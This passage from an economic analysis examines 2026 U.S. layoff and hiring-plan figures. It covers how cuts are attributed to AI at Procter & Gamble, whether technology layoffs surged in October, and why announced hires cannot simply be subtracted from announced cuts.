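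Procter & Gamble's cuts also show how much the AI total depends on the reason assigned to each cut. The company and the cosmetics maker Estée Lauder were behind the 10,057 cuts in Consumer Products in August. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 8,743 cuts that month, about 7,500 more than usual. If the extra cuts were Procter & Gamble's, Challenger must have assigned most of them to another reason, because it attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI across the entire economy. The most likely reason is restructuring, which accounted for 16,173 cuts. The reason given for the company's cuts would then have changed from restructuring to AI in three months, perhaps because the second plan really was about automation, or perhaps because the company described it differently.

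There is a reasonable case that AI-related job cuts are spreading across industries. Two large employers in unrelated industries told investors within weeks of each other that they expect to need fewer people because of AI and automation. Other companies may follow, especially if investors approve. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial website 中财网, likewise describes a wave of restructuring outside technology.

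But Procter & Gamble's cuts don't clearly reflect the same process as in the technology sector, where companies were probably moving money from staff to data centres and other AI spending. The company has no comparable data-centre costs. Its plan concerns the people who make and ship its products, and includes factory automation of a kind that companies have pursued for decades. Challenger could have filed the cuts from that automation under "Technological Update (automation)" instead.

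The months before November also fit poorly with a gradual spread. If many employers outside technology had been turning to AI to reduce their staff, the number of such cuts should have grown from August through October. Challenger attributed only 8,688 cuts to AI in those three months across all industries, fewer than in July alone. For now, two big announcements explain the pattern better than a gradual spread does. Several months of AI-attributed cuts at smaller employers would be needed to change that conclusion.

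### Was there a new wave of technology layoffs in October?

On 23 October, *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that about 196,000 technology workers had been affected so far that year, and named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Some headlines that month gave the impression of another surge, but a large cumulative total does not show that layoffs were rising in October. Challenger had already counted 123,653 technology cuts by the end of May.

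EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026) describes an estimate for October alone. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news service, combined announced plans, reported figures and entries from layoff trackers. This method could count the same layoff twice, or count both a plan and the departures that follow from it. Even so, the total is less than a sixth of the technology cuts Challenger counted in April.

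Challenger's figures rule out a wave of technology cuts on April's scale in October. *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that employers in all industries announced 43,994 cuts that month, the fewest for an October in three years. Technology companies announced 16,375 cuts in September and October combined. Even if all of them had come in October, that would be half of April's technology total.

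Technology's share is less certain because October's total was so low. If all 16,375 cuts came in October, technology's share that month would have been 37%, close to its share in April. If Challenger's October figure was near NDTV Profit's 5,000, the share was about 11% in October and about 26% in September. The second case is more plausible because it agrees with an independent count, but that count covers different companies and uses different rules.

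Unemployment claims don't suggest a broader wave either. Reuters' *US weekly jobless claims at 57-year lows amid low layoffs* (2026) reported 189,000 new claims in the last week of October, and by early December the weekly figure had fallen to 181,000. WARN notices for December, which Blake took from the website WARNTracker, covered more than 4,000 workers. The largest covered 2,346 workers at the ice-cream maker Dreyer's and 875 at the cable company Comcast. The notices are weaker evidence than the Challenger count because a plan announced in October could easily take effect after December.

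### Technology's hiring plans

Technology companies also announced more hiring while they were announcing these cuts. From January to April 2026 they announced plans to fill only 2,230 jobs, 1,980 of them in April, according to CME Group. They announced another 11,250 in May. By the end of August the year's total was 19,751, more than in any other industry and three and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025.

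Much of the rise in technology's hiring plans came from one month, as was true of the cuts. May accounts for 57% of the sector's planned hires through August, and June for only 1,281 hires. In the text of the May release, Automotive leads all industries in hiring plans for the year with 12,258, but in its table Technology is ahead with 13,480.

Technology's net job losses through August can't be calculated by subtracting its 19,751 planned hires from its 155,126 planned cuts, mainly because employers announce a much smaller share of their hiring than of their layoffs. A company that lays off thousands of people usually has to file notices and often wants investors to know, but one that recruits a few hundred engineers through its website has no reason to issue a statement. In April, employers in the information sector, as the government defines it, hired about 78,000 people, while technology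 companies announced plans to hire 1,980. The two sectors don't match exactly, but the differences in their definitions are too small to explain that gap.

Seasonal jobs cause the opposite error. In October 2025, technology accounted for 250,466 of the 283,138 hires that employers announced, according to CME Group, almost entirely because of Amazon's temporary holiday hiring. Technology companies had announced 141,159 cuts in the first ten months of that year. Subtracting those cuts from technology's planned hires in October would show a gain of more than 109,000 jobs, even though most of the new jobs were short-term warehouse work and the cuts included thousands of permanent corporate jobs.

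Seasonal hiring also makes the growth rate of hiring plans across the whole economy erratic. Plans were up 37% on the year before through August and 36% through November, but CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) reported a rise of 3% with the September figures. The rate fell and recovered because a few big employers announce their holiday hiring in September one year and October the next. About 72% of the hiring plans announced through November were seasonal, according to Human Resources Director.

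The timing of cuts and hires also differs. Andy Challenger said in early September that employers didn't appear to be filling their planned positions quickly, and some of the cuts will also take years. A company can also announce both for the same team, for example if it dismisses 100 support staff and plans to recruit 100 machine-learning engineers. Its headcount would stay the same, but subtracting the hires from the cuts would hide that 100 people had lost their jobs.
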